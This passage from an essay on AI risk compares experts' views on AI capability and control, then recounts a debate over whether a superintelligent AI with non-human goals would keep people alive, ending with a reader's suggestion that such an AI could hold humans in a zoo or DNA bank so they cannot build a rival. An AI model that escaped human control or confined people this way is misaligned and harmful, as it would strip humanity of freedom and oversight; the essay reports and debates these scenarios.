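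Yudkowsky and Page are at opposite ends of any scale from doom to bliss, yet they agree that AI will be immensely capable and that humans won't control it. Their disagreement is in the last column. Aschenbrenner differs from Yudkowsky mainly in the second-to-last column. LeCun and Amodei both expect engineers to decide an AI's goals, but Amodei, whose company sells AI, thinks they might fail.

Nobody in the table expects an AI to want people to suffer. The dispute in the last column is about how demanding an AI's goals would be, which Yudkowsky and Barak debated under Aaronson and Barak's post. Yudkowsky objected that people keep describing the AI he has in mind as obsessed with a single goal. He could equally imagine a mind with thousands of small desires, none of them for human happiness, where nine-tenths were easy to satisfy and the rest required all the nearby galaxies. Barak answered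 that a thousand such goals are much the same as one. He wrote that humans have no goal that demands so much, and have slowly learned to preserve other species, partly because nobody can foresee what will turn out to be useful. He argued that an intelligent AI would face the same uncertainty and might therefore keep people around.

A reader called Paul replied that the AI wouldn't need to keep many people. A small zoo or a bank of DNA would preserve the option, and people in a zoo can't build a rival AI.
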